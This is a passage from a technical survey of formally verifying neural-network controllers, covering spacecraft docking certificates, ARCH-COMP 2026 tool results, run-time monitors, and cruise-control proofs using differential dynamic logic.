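| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

The table lists the sizes of the submitted networks, whether or not any tool proved anything about them. The networks grew each year from 2020 to 2022, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023). But the benchmarks closest to closed-loop control involve the smallest networks in the table.

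The size of the input region matters at least as much. A robustness proof usually covers a tiny region around one input, such as a single image with slight changes to its pixels. In such a region most ReLUs are always active or always inactive, which leaves few cases to split. Katz and colleagues tested whether one ACAS Xu network's advisory could change when each input moved by a small amount. For one starting point, proving that it could not took about four hours for changes of up to 0.1 and six seconds for changes of up to 0.01. Their seventh property covered nearly the whole range of inputs, and Reluplex ran out of time checking it on a network of the same size.

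Verifiers also differ in the guarantees they give. A sound but incomplete verifier can be run on a very large network because it is allowed to return "unknown". Some tools guarantee even less, such as NNV, which has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for collision avoidance in which none was both complete and scalable.

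For a controller, a few thousand neurons is the more relevant of the two figures, because the safety requirement covers every operating condition and proofs about tiny regions around chosen inputs do not establish it. The figure is only a rough guide, though. Controllers like this one have few inputs, which makes it practical to split the input ranges or to round the input values, as Bak and Tran did. Rounding works for a network of any size, because the checker only has to run the network on each combination of rounded values. The number of runs depends on the number of inputs. With 100 grid values per input, five inputs give 10 billion combinations and ten give 10²⁰.

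## Spacecraft docking: checking the policy together with the motion it controls

The proofs about individual ACAS Xu networks did not rule out collisions because they did not cover the aircraft's motion over time. Spacecraft docking has become a test case for methods that do. The spacecraft's motion follows linear equations with only four state variables, yet several of the standard methods failed on it.

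### The task and its two requirements

A spacecraft called the deputy has to reach another called the chief. Ravaioli and colleagues published the task in 2022 as part of a set of aerospace benchmarks. The state consists of the deputy's position relative to the chief, (x, y), and its velocity, (vx, vy). The action is a pair of thrusts, Fx and Fy, each between −1 and 1 newton. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, give the plant model as

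dvx/dt = 2n·vy + 3n²·x + Fx/m

dvy/dt = −2n·vx + Fy/m,

where m is the deputy's mass, 12 kg, and n = 0.001027 radians per second describes the orbital motion. These are the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation of how two nearby objects in orbit move relative to each other. Close to the chief, the orbital terms are tiny. At 10 metres, 3n²·x is about 0.00003 m/s², while full thrust produces 0.083 m/s².

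The first requirement is a speed limit of 0.2 + 2n·d metres per second at distance d, which is about 0.22 at 10 metres. The second is that the deputy eventually docks, meaning that it comes within half a metre of the chief. The speed limit is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, and docking is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A finite simulation can show that the deputy breaks the speed limit, but it can't show that the deputy never docks, because the deputy might still dock after the simulation ends.

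The policy is a neural network trained with PPO in RLlib, one of the libraries in the PPO comparison. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained networks of seven sizes and simulated 4,000 runs with each. Six of the seven docked in at least 99% of runs, but the share of runs that respected the speed limit ranged from 5% for two layers of 32 neurons to 100% for two layers of 64. It was 92% for two layers of 200. Even 4,000 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate as high as about one in 1,300.

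The simplest way to prove properties over several time steps is to give a network verifier one copy of the policy for each step. Most of the networks took an average of at least 50 steps to dock. For a policy with two layers of 20 neurons each, 50 copies contain 2,000 ReLUs, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

### Following a set of states through time

Reachability analysis avoids the copies by handling one step at a time, with sets of states in place of single states:

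1. Start with a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Compute a set that contains every action the network can choose in those states.
3. Use the plant model to compute a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Compare this set with the requirement, then return to step 2.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. If one of them lies entirely inside the goal, every run has reached the goal. The computed sets may be too large but never too small, so a set that contains an unsafe state doesn't prove that the system is unsafe.

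If a tool overestimates the range of possible positions at one step, the error carries into the next and grows. Suppose the cart with the good controller, u = −0.5x, starts anywhere between −1 and 1. As in the first section, a tool that treats x and u as independent puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. The second step gives −2.25 to 2.25, and after six steps the computed range extends more than 11 metres in each direction. The tool therefore can't prove that the cart stays within the 10-metre limit, although the cart is actually within 2 centimetres of the mark by then.

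The linear bounds that network verifiers use limit this growth, because they preserve most of the link between x and u. Suppose the bounds guarantee only that u lies within 0.1 of −0.5x. A set that extends r metres from the mark then becomes one that extends 0.5r + 0.1 metres. Starting from 1, the sizes are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, approaching 0.2. This proves that the cart stays safe, but not that it gets within 0.1 metres of the mark. Proving that would require the tool to find tighter bounds as the set shrinks.

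With several state variables, the shape of the sets adds another error. When a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. Eight such turns bring the square back to its original position, but a tool that replaces the shape with its upright box after every turn ends up with a box 16 times as wide as the square.

### Reachability attempts that failed on docking

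Mandal and colleagues tried to build a sequence of sets leading from the starting states into the docking region, but could not find one that ended inside it. They also worked backwards, looking for a set of states from which every run enters the docking region within a few steps, then a set that leads into that one, and so on. They had difficulty making each earlier set large enough.

Their third attempt divided the state space into a grid of cells covering positions up to 10 metres from the chief along each axis and velocities up to 1.6 m/s. They drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever the verifier Marabou found that some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. If the arrows form no cycle and none leaves the grid, every run must end in the docking region.

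The arrows can form cycles that no real run follows, because they show which cells are connected but not whether the same spacecraft could follow two arrows in succession. Suppose a cart moves 0.4 metres left at every step and the cells are 1 metre wide. A cart at 0.9 moves to 0.5, which is in the same cell, so the cell gets an arrow to itself. Following that arrow repeatedly would keep the cart in the cell forever, but a real cart leaves within three steps. Mandal and colleagues ruled out such one-cell loops by choosing cells in which a velocity either never changes sign or covers such a narrow range that the spacecraft must leave it. Longer cycles remained even with smaller cells, and from every cell some path of arrows left the grid. In one of these paths, the deputy approaches the chief for three cells, then jumps to a cell with the opposite velocity and drifts away.

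### Looking several steps ahead

Every single step must preserve an invariant. k-induction relaxes this requirement by checking k steps ahead from an arbitrary state. To prove that the spacecraft arrives, researchers look for a quantity that cannot decrease forever and show that it decreases within every k steps.

Distance to the chief is the natural candidate, but a deputy that is drifting away has to brake first, and its distance grows while it does. Mandal and colleagues therefore set out to prove that after k steps at least one of two quantities has fallen by some fixed amount ε:

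- the Manhattan distance |x| + |y|, or
- the corresponding measure of speed, |vx| + |vy|.

These measures replace ordinary distance and speed because Marabou can handle absolute values but not square roots. The deputy must move closer at some point, because if the distance never fell, the speed would have to fall by ε repeatedly until it was negative, which is impossible.

The check covered positions up to 25 metres from the chief along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 m/s. Whenever Marabou timed out on a region, the team divided it further, and they ended up with 71 regions. The property held in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds to verify, but the slowest took over an hour. Regions close to the chief were the hardest to verify.

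This doesn't prove that the deputy docks, as Mandal and colleagues acknowledge. It might move closer once and then drift away. They state a second property that would rule this out, that a deputy moving closer keeps making progress, but leave its proof to future work. The check also covered only states inside the stated bounds, but the argument holds only if the property is true in every state the deputy passes through.

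### Training a policy so that it can be verified

The same method failed on the original benchmark policy, which had two layers of 256 neurons. In many regions, Marabou found a counterexample for every k that the team tried. In one counterexample, the deputy starts about 0.7 metres from the chief and moves steadily away for many steps before it turns around. It would presumably dock eventually, but a proof that covers only a few steps can't show this.

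Mandal and colleagues changed the design and trained a new policy:

| Part of the design | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distance in training | Up to 150 m | Up to 5 m |
| Docking radius in training | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| Inputs | Position, velocity, speed and speed limit | Position and velocity |
| Neurons per hidden layer | 256 | 20 |
| Activation function | tanh, a smooth curve | ReLU |
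| Distance in the reward | Ordinary | Manhattan |

They also reshaped the reward for approaching the chief. For a Manhattan distance D, let

Φ(D) = 2·2^(−D/5) + 2·2^(−D/0.5).

The reward for a step is the increase in Φ. Moving from 5 metres to 4.5 earns about 0.07, while moving from 1 metre to 0.5 earns about 0.62, so the reward strongly favours finishing the approach. From the starting point of the earlier counterexample, the new policy flies almost straight to the chief.

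These changes make the proof possible partly by making the task easier. The verified network is a different, much smaller controller than the one in the benchmark, and it was trained from starting positions much closer to the chief. This is a reasonable compromise for an engineer who can choose the controller, but it doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network.

### Certificates

A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state, such that a condition on single steps guarantees the behaviour of whole runs. It combines a Lyapunov function, which falls as the system approaches its goal, with a barrier function, which separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. For numbers β < α and ε > 0, a certificate has to meet three conditions:

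1. V is at most β in every starting state.
2. V is at least α in every unsafe state.
3. From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, one step lowers V by at least ε.

A run starts with V at or below β, and V decreases at every step until the run reaches the goal, so V can never rise to α and the run can never enter an unsafe state. If V has a lowest value, it can't decrease forever, so the run must reach the goal.

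For the cart with u = −0.5x, V can be the distance |x|. The cart starts within 1 metre of the mark, the unsafe states are more than 10 metres away, and the goal is to get within 0.1 metres, so β = 1 and α = 10. Each step halves the distance, which outside the goal is a drop of at least 0.05, so all three conditions hold with ε = 0.05. The conditions also guarantee that the cart reaches the goal within 20 steps, because V starts at no more than 1, falls by at least 0.05 per step outside the goal, and cannot go below 0. The cart actually needs at most four steps.

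For docking, nobody knows a suitable formula, so Mandal and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as the certificate V. The controller has two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate has two layers of 30. Condition 3 involves the controller once and the certificate twice, before and after a time step, so the query contains about 160 ReLUs however long the docking takes. The plant model fits into the same query because, for a fixed time step, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the thrusts. The speed limit contains square roots, so the team replaces it with a slightly stricter limit made of straight pieces. They also replace the circular docking region with a square inside it, with sides of 0.7 metres.

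### Learning a certificate and checking it

Training starts from a controller that PPO has already produced. The program samples states and penalises each violation of the conditions. For condition 3 the penalty is

ReLU(δ + ε + V(next state) − V(state)),

which is zero once V falls by at least ε plus a small margin δ. Training adjusts the certificate and the controller together until the total penalty on the samples is zero. Marabou then searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, the program adds nearby states to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when Marabou proves that no violation exists, or after 12 hours. The controller that comes out has therefore changed since PPO training, and its final adjustments came from the certificate's conditions rather than from the reward.

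With filtering, a small wrapper first checks whether a state is in the goal or unsafe. It returns −10 for goal states and 1.2 for unsafe states without running the network. Condition 2 then holds by construction, since α is only slightly above 1 and so below 1.2. Filtering also helps learning, because an untrained certificate might otherwise assign a docked state a high value, making a correct final step into the goal look like a violation of condition 3.

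Composition divides the journey into stages. The team first trains a controller and certificate for a small starting region. The next training stage covers a larger region, and its goal is any state that the first certificate covers, meaning any safe state where that certificate's value is at most β. In flight, a simple rule selects the current stage's controller and switches to the next one when the spacecraft reaches that stage's goal. In the cart example, one controller might bring the cart from 10 metres to within 1 metre, where the controller above takes over.

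The team ran every configuration five times. The table gives the number of successful runs and their average time. For a region of ±3 m, x and y both start between −3 and 3 metres. The deputy always starts at rest.

| Starting region | Plain certificate | Filtered | Filtered and composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5, 3.0 hours | 5 of 5, 1.4 hours | Not needed |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.9 hours | Not needed |
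| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 1.8 hours | 5 of 5, 2.6 hours (2 stages) |
| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.8 hours (2 stages) |
| ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 2.7 hours (3 stages) |
| ±11 m | Not tried | Not tried | 5 of 5, 7.7 hours (5 stages) |

The times for composed certificates include only the fastest run of each earlier stage, so the total computing effort was greater. For example, the ±4 m result builds on a ±3 m certificate that only two of five runs produced. Even so, filtering made an almost infeasible search feasible for small regions, and composition extended it to larger ones.

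This is the strongest result on docking, because it proves both requirements for every start in the region with no time limit. However, it gives only a very loose bound on how long the deputy takes to dock. The team used ε = 0.0000001 and β = 1. If V never falls below −10, the value for docked states, the certificate allows up to 110 million steps, while simulated runs typically took between 50 and 60. An operator with limited fuel would need a separate proof that the deputy docks within a useful time. The region is also small compared with the 150 metres of the original benchmark.

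### The state of the tools in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools for closed-loop verification, the counterpart of VNN-COMP for networks connected to a plant. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks. All four use reachability analysis, and their set representations preserve some of the dependence between state and action that the crude cart calculation discarded.

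| Benchmark | Tools that proved the requirement | Tools that found a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | All four | None |
| Cart with a rotating weight | All but immrax for three controllers, immrax for two | None |
| Unicycle | All but immrax | None |
| Vertical collision avoidance | All but immrax, for slow initial descents | All but immrax, for fast ones |
| Single pendulum | All but immrax | immrax |
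| Double pendulum | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach for one controller | All but immrax for the other |
| Airplane | None | All but immrax |
| Attitude control | All but immrax | immrax (unclear) |
| Quadrotor | CORA and CROWN-Reach | None |
| Robot navigation | CORA and CROWN-Reach for two controllers, the others for one | None |
| CartPole | CORA, for a smaller set of starts | None |
| Spacecraft docking | None | None |

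At least one tool settled every question in ten of the 12 benchmarks. For vertical collision avoidance, the tools settled only a simplified version in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst, although the requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose. The immrax result on attitude control is unclear because the report's text describes a proof but its table shows a violation.

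In robot navigation, the way a controller was trained greatly affected how hard it was to verify. One of the two controllers was trained in the usual way. The other was trained on whole sets of states at a time, which made its behaviour less sensitive to small changes. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, and two of the tools proved the requirement only for the second.

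The docking benchmark requires less than the certificates proved, since the deputy only has to stay within the speed limit for 40 seconds. But its network has two layers of 256 neurons, and the deputy starts 70 to 106 metres away along each axis, moving at up to 0.28 m/s in each direction. The reachable set that CORA computes "explodes over time", although its simulations look stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit.

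The narrow margin at the start is probably part of the reason too. At the nearest corner of the starting region, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the deputy may be moving at 0.396 m/s, so an error of less than 0.01 m/s in the computed velocity is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach did prove the same nonlinear requirement for starting velocities up to 0.14 m/s, where the margin is about 0.2 m/s.

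The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became much faster on several of them. The networks in the benchmarks still have at most a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that CartPole remains difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds. A ten-second run therefore requires 500 passes through the network, and each pass can enlarge the computed set of reachable states.

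### Checking a certificate during operation

A proof over the whole state space covers many states that the system will never reach. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) propose a monitor that checks the certificate while the system runs. It observes the current state, computes a region containing every state the system could reach in the next few moments, and verifies the certificate's conditions only in that region. If the check fails, the monitor issues a warning and can start a backup controller.

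This can greatly reduce the number of points to check. If a check needs ten sample points along each dimension, covering a space with four state variables takes 10,000 points, while covering a single path takes about ten. The actual number lies in between because the monitor has to cover a region around the path.

The monitor must also finish each check before the next observation. If it observes the system every p seconds and the backup needs h seconds to make the system safe, each check must cover the next 2p + h seconds. The extra 2p allows for the time the check takes and the wait until the next result. With an observation every 0.1 seconds and a backup that needs 2 seconds, the monitor has 0.1 seconds to verify the next 2.2 seconds.

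Henzinger and colleagues applied the method to a satellite rendezvous task and report that the monitor detected violations with minimal overhead. The monitor warns during operation that the certificate may fail soon, rather than proving safety before launch, so it helps only if a safe backup exists. The barrier functions in the study concern safety, so they can't show that the satellite will ever arrive.

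### What the proofs assume about the plant

The docking proofs treat the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations as exact. They assume that the deputy's mass stays at 12 kg, although thrusters usually burn fuel, and that the controller receives its exact position and velocity. They also assume that the thrusters deliver exactly the commanded force without delay, and that all motion stays in the plane. Time advances in fixed steps, so the proofs cover the state at the end of each step but not in between. This gap is small for the speed limit, because velocity changes almost linearly with time under constant thrust.

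A proof for one plant does not necessarily hold for a slightly different one. Suppose the cart's motor multiplies every command by g, so that the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + g·u(t). With u = −0.5x, each step multiplies the position by 1 − 0.5g. The cart approaches the mark for any g between 0 and 4, but at g = 5 the factor is −1.5 and the cart swings further away each time. A proof for g = 1 alone does not cover g = 1.1, even though the controller would still work there. To cover such differences, the engineer can treat g as another unknown and prove the property for every value in a range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The docking studies did not include such a range, and their certificates guarantee a drop of only 0.0000001 per step, so a very small unmodelled force could invalidate the proof even if the deputy still docked safely.

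In ARCH-COMP's single pendulum benchmark, the result depends on how the controller's timing is modelled. Three tools model a controller that reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command until the next reading. They proved that the pendulum is within the required range of angles from 0.5 seconds onwards. Immrax can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a run that enters the range too late. The network and the equations of motion are the same in both cases. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already attributed differing results on this benchmark to the two interpretations. Both results are correct for their own models, but only the first model matches a device that samples every 0.05 seconds.

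Most ARCH-COMP benchmarks also treat the equations as exact, though the unicycle model includes a small bounded disturbance. Run-time checking depends less on the model because the monitor restarts its prediction from each observed state, so errors have less time to build up. It still assumes that the observations are correct and that the predicted region contains every state the system could reach.

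If disturbances are random and have no useful bound, there may be no certificate whose value falls at every step. The value of a supermartingale certificate only has to fall on average. Suppose the cart's motor ignores one command in ten, and every other command halves the distance |x| to the goal. The distance doesn't fall at every step, but its expected value after a step is 0.1|x| + 0.9 × 0.5|x| = 0.55|x|. This is enough to prove that the cart reaches the goal with probability 1.

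The expected number of steps to the goal has the same property, since it falls by exactly 1 on average with each step. It is also a value function, which is something reinforcement learning already estimates. The title of a 2026 paper, *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, refers to this connection. A learned value function is only an estimate, so a verifier would still have to check that it falls as required, and the result would depend on having the right disturbance probabilities.

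## Cruise control: carrying a proof about the vehicle over to the network

The docking researchers had to train a second network as a certificate because nobody knew a formula for the safe states. For a car following another car, such a formula can be derived from school physics. VerSAILLE, a method developed by Teuber and colleagues, uses formulas of this kind. An expert proves once that a set of control actions keeps the car safe indefinitely, and a verifier then checks that the network always picks an action from that set. Sirman and colleagues, whose antibiotic-dosing proof has a similar two-part structure, call this line of work particularly relevant to theirs.

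### How much room a car needs to brake

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. In the paper's model, the car in front drives at constant speed. Let d be the gap between the cars, c the closing speed (positive while the gap shrinks), and a the acceleration of the rear car. If the rear car brakes at a rate B, the closing speed reaches zero after c/B seconds, and the gap shrinks by c²/(2B) in that time. A car closing at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² therefore needs 2 seconds and a gap of 10 metres to match the speed of the car in front. If the gap is exactly 10 metres, the bumpers touch just as the closing speed reaches zero.

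Reaction time adds to this distance. The controller picks a new acceleration at least every T seconds, and the car keeps its current acceleration until then. With T = 0.1, a coasting car travels another metre before it can brake, so it needs 11 metres. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² instead, it needs 11.4 metres.

In general, an acceleration a is acceptable if

2B · (d − cT − aT²/2) > (c + aT)².

The left bracket is the gap at the next decision and the right bracket is the closing speed at that moment, so the condition ensures that the car will still have room to stop. (The full formula has an extra clause for when the gap stops shrinking partway through the interval.) At a gap of 12 metres, the car in the example may still accelerate at 4.7 m/s², but at 10.5 metres it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder.

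### A proof that covers many controllers at once

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. Its programs contain ordinary assignments, tests and loops. They can also give a variable an arbitrary value, or let variables change according to a differential equation for an arbitrary time. In simplified form, the cruise-control model has two parts:

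- **ctrl:** set a to −B, or to any value between −B and the maximum acceleration A that meets the condition above.
- **plant:** let d change at the rate −c and c at the rate a, for at most T seconds.

The safety requirement then becomes

start → [(ctrl; plant)*] d > 0.

The star means that the two parts repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The program ctrl is a control envelope, which describes all the actions a controller may take. A proof of the formula therefore covers every controller that stays within the envelope.

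The proof uses the invariant that the gap is positive and 2Bd ≥ c², which means the car can still stop in time. Full braking preserves the invariant because 2Bd and c² then change at the same rate, −2Bc, so their difference stays constant. The condition on a preserves it for the other actions. The result therefore has no time limit, unlike the reachability results for docking. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks the argument. Because the argument compares rates of change, it doesn't need a formula for the car's position over time, and the same approach works for systems whose equations have no such formula.

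### From the envelope to a question about the network

A technique called ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, turns an envelope into an arithmetic formula over the current state and the chosen action. If the formula holds for some d, c and a, the envelope permits that action in that state. VerSAILLE combines this formula with the invariant and gives the verifier one property to prove:

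if d > 0 and 2Bd ≥ c², then the network's action for (d, c) satisfies the ModelPlex formula.

If the property is true, a car that starts inside the invariant stays there, because the network outputs only actions from the envelope. The verifier therefore needs to analyze only one copy of the network, however long the trip. It also has to exclude states outside the invariant, because even full braking fails there, so no network could satisfy the property.

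To make this argument rigorous, Teuber and colleagues define a dL program that behaves exactly like the network. They prove that if a sound verifier finds no violation, the original safety formula holds with this program in place of ctrl. This gives a dL theorem about one particular network, but it depends on the verifier being sound and the network computing with exact numbers.

### Handling the polynomials

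The braking condition contains the square of the closing speed, and its extra clause multiplies the acceleration by the gap. However, verifiers such as Marabou accept only linear conditions like d ≥ 2c + 1. They also require a fixed logical layout, while an envelope can combine dozens of conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure called Mosaic and built it into a tool, N3V.

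Mosaic first adds straight-line bounds to the curves. With B = 5, the invariant requires d ≥ c²/10. That curve never falls below its tangent at c = 5, the line d = c − 2.5, so every state in the invariant also satisfies d ≥ c − 2.5. A linear verifier can search this slightly larger set.

The procedure then cuts the input space into tiles. Within a tile, each linear condition on the inputs is either true everywhere or false everywhere, which leaves one simple query per tile. For one of the aircraft networks discussed below, multiplying out all the conditions could have produced 39 trillion combinations, but Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

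An existing verifier, nnenum, answers these queries. When nnenum finds a violation, N3V extends it to a counterexample region, a set of inputs around the violation in which no ReLU switches between active and inactive. In this region, the network reduces to one linear formula. N3V substitutes that formula into the original polynomial condition and passes the result to Z3, a general solver. For cruise control, the only unknowns left are d and c, no matter how large the network is.

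This exact check removes false alarms. For example, a state with a closing speed of 10 and a gap of 8 satisfies the straight-line bound, which requires a gap of 7.5, but not the invariant, which requires a gap of 10. The car can no longer stop in time from that state, so the network's action there doesn't matter. Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for networks built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks.

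### Results for cars, aircraft and an airship

The researchers trained two networks with PPO, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four. They set A and B to 100 and T to 0.1. If the units are metres and seconds, the car can brake at about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the experiment is more a test of the method than of a realistic car.

Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs. One such action, at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, led to a crash, although full braking would have needed a gap of only 3.1. The team then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds, N3V proved the network safe except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over.

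None of six general-purpose solvers could settle the same question for either version of this network. Four closed-loop tools did little better, even when tried on only 0.009% of the states. One proved safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three gave no answer.

The largest case study was on vertical collision avoidance, where each network handles one possible previous advisory and gives the next climb or descent advisory. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope for this problem in dL, so Teuber and colleagues only had to check the networks, which have 270 ReLUs each. They considered intruders in level flight.

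| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
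| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb and the network reverses the instruction, leading to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" succeeded only with the exact check, because the straight-line bounds alone left false alarms.

A network labeled "safe" in this table could still wrongly report that there is no danger, because the analysis leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict". Even the two safe networks have counterexamples when the intruder climbs or descends.

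The third study concerned a Zeppelin that had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. Its network completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, but N3V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space and confirmed 72 counterexample regions. The training had used random gusts, which almost never produced the dangerous sequences.

### The envelope as a design

An envelope defines a set of permitted actions for every state, and the network follows it if its action is always in that set. Like the ACAS Xu table, an envelope is a design that trained weights can be shown to follow, but it is not limited to grid points and leaves the network free to optimise comfort or fuel consumption within the permitted set.

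This freedom also makes the envelope an incomplete design. A cruise controller that always brakes at full force satisfies the formula but is useless for driving, so testing is still needed to show how well the network does its job.

The method mainly requires expertise, because someone has to model the vehicle, choose an envelope that isn't needlessly strict, and find an invariant. The proofs need little computing time. In a later study of highway driving, KeYmaera X finished each one in under two minutes. The expert work can also be reused after the network is retrained, when only the network check has to run again. Published envelopes exist for several kinds of vehicle, and a tool called CESAR can generate some automatically. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) also uses dL to verify control envelopes.

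The guarantee holds only as long as the real car behaves like the model. N3V checked gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200, so the proof doesn't cover a trip that leaves this range. The assumption that the front car keeps a constant speed is a more serious limitation. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s² while the car behind brakes at 5, the closing speed falls by only 2 m/s every second. If both keep braking until the gap stops shrinking, the car in the first example needs 25 metres instead of 10.

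### When the front car brakes

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) removed this assumption in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. In their highway model, the front car may accelerate or brake at any time within fixed limits. The envelope depends on where the two cars would stop if the front car braked as hard as possible and the rear car braked only at its guaranteed minimum. For example, if both drive at 30 m/s, and the front car's maximum braking is 7.5 m/s² and the rear car's guaranteed minimum is 5 m/s², they would stop after 60 and 90 metres. The gap therefore has to exceed 30 metres, plus a car length and an allowance for reaction time.

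The case study came with its own simulator and trained networks, but the simulator did not match the written specification. Its "brake" action lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and speed up. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting and trained a new network. N3V took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 counterexample regions. A region does not always lead to a crash, because the front car may not behave in the worst possible way. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes with normal traffic and 3,593 when the front car braked hard.

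The researchers trained a second network with front cars that braked suddenly. It completed 1,000 simulated runs behind braking cars without a crash, but N3V found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

Some of those crashes happened even when the car made an emergency stop, although the proof rules out a crash in that case. The simulator moves the cars in coarse time steps. With finer steps, these emergency stops prevented the crash, but the network's own choice still caused one in almost all of these cases.

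### Using the same formula while the car drives

A network that fails verification may still be usable, because software on the car can evaluate the ModelPlex formula before each action. Suppose the gap is 10.5 metres, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the network selects coasting. The formula is false for coasting, so a run-time monitor replaces the action with full braking. A shield instead picks the permitted action that the network ranks highest, which might be gentler. Both methods use only the network's outputs, so they work for networks too large to verify. They need a safe action to fall back on, and the formula's guarantee still holds only if the car behaves like the model.

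Prebet and colleagues tested the monitor and the shield on their first network, starting from states where a crash was avoidable. The unprotected network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs behind a braking car. With either protection, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. Their monitor was a Python version of the VeriPhy system, without VeriPhy's verified translation to machine code.

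Designers could also build the formula into the reward. Moving everything in the braking condition to one side gives a margin that is positive for permitted actions:

m = 2B · (d − cT − aT²/2) − (c + aT)².

In the situation above, coasting gives a margin of −5, while braking at 3 m/s² gives about +1. A penalty proportional to any negative margin would encourage the network to stay within the envelope, much as the docking team penalised violations of its certificate. The penalty would only make violations less likely, so the trained network would still need verification or a monitor. A shield can also operate during training, preventing the agent from taking any forbidden action.

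### Allowing for inexact commands

The original proof also assumes that the car carries out each command exactly. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) showed that the cruise-control envelope depends on this assumption. At a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, only braking at the full 5 m/s² prevents a collision. If rounding or worn brakes reduce the braking to 4.9 m/s², the car needs 10.2 metres and collides.

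They treat the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent then changes it by up to a fixed amount. An envelope is robust if the controller always has an action that stays safe whatever the opponent does. The original envelope was not robust, so they revised it and proved the new version both safe and robust. They then verified a cruise-control network for errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes assuming exact commands.

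The error bound gives programmers a definite tolerance. The tool Daisy generated code for the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a limited number of digits, and calculated that the rounding error stays within the bound. The team did the same for the two safe aircraft networks. The proof of safety for unlimited time therefore also covers the device's rounded calculation, provided that the remaining sensor and brake errors also fit within the bound and that the code generator and hardware compiler work correctly.

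## Replacing the network with a short program that can be verified

The cruise-control proof started from a braking formula that an expert had derived by hand, but for many plants no such formula is known. Zhu and colleagues, whose pendulum example appeared in the first section, train a network in the usual way, automatically search for a short program that imitates it, and prove that the program keeps the plant safe. The program can then control the plant by itself or serve as a fallback for the network.

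### Fitting a template to the network

The engineer first chooses a template, a formula with blanks. For the pendulum, with angle η and angular velocity ω, the push is

a = θ₁·η + θ₂·ω,

and a search fills in θ₁ and θ₂. It starts with both at zero, nudges them in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and runs both versions in a simulator. At every state along these runs it compares the program's action with the network's, and it adds a large penalty for unsafe states. Then it moves the numbers towards the better version.

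Suppose the cart's network outputs −0.5x and the template is u = θx. At x = 1, θ = 0.1 misses the network's action by 0.6 and θ = −0.1 misses it by 0.4, so the search moves θ below zero. Further rounds bring it close to −0.5.

The simulator runs the program rather than the network because small differences in action can lead the program into states the network would never reach, and the program has to act sensibly in those states too.

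Training a network first can make a safe program easier to find. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear program directly to control a pendulum, with the push limited to between −1 and 1, but neither reinforcement learning nor random search produced a safe one. When the search had the trained network to imitate, it quickly found a safe program.

### Searching for an invariant

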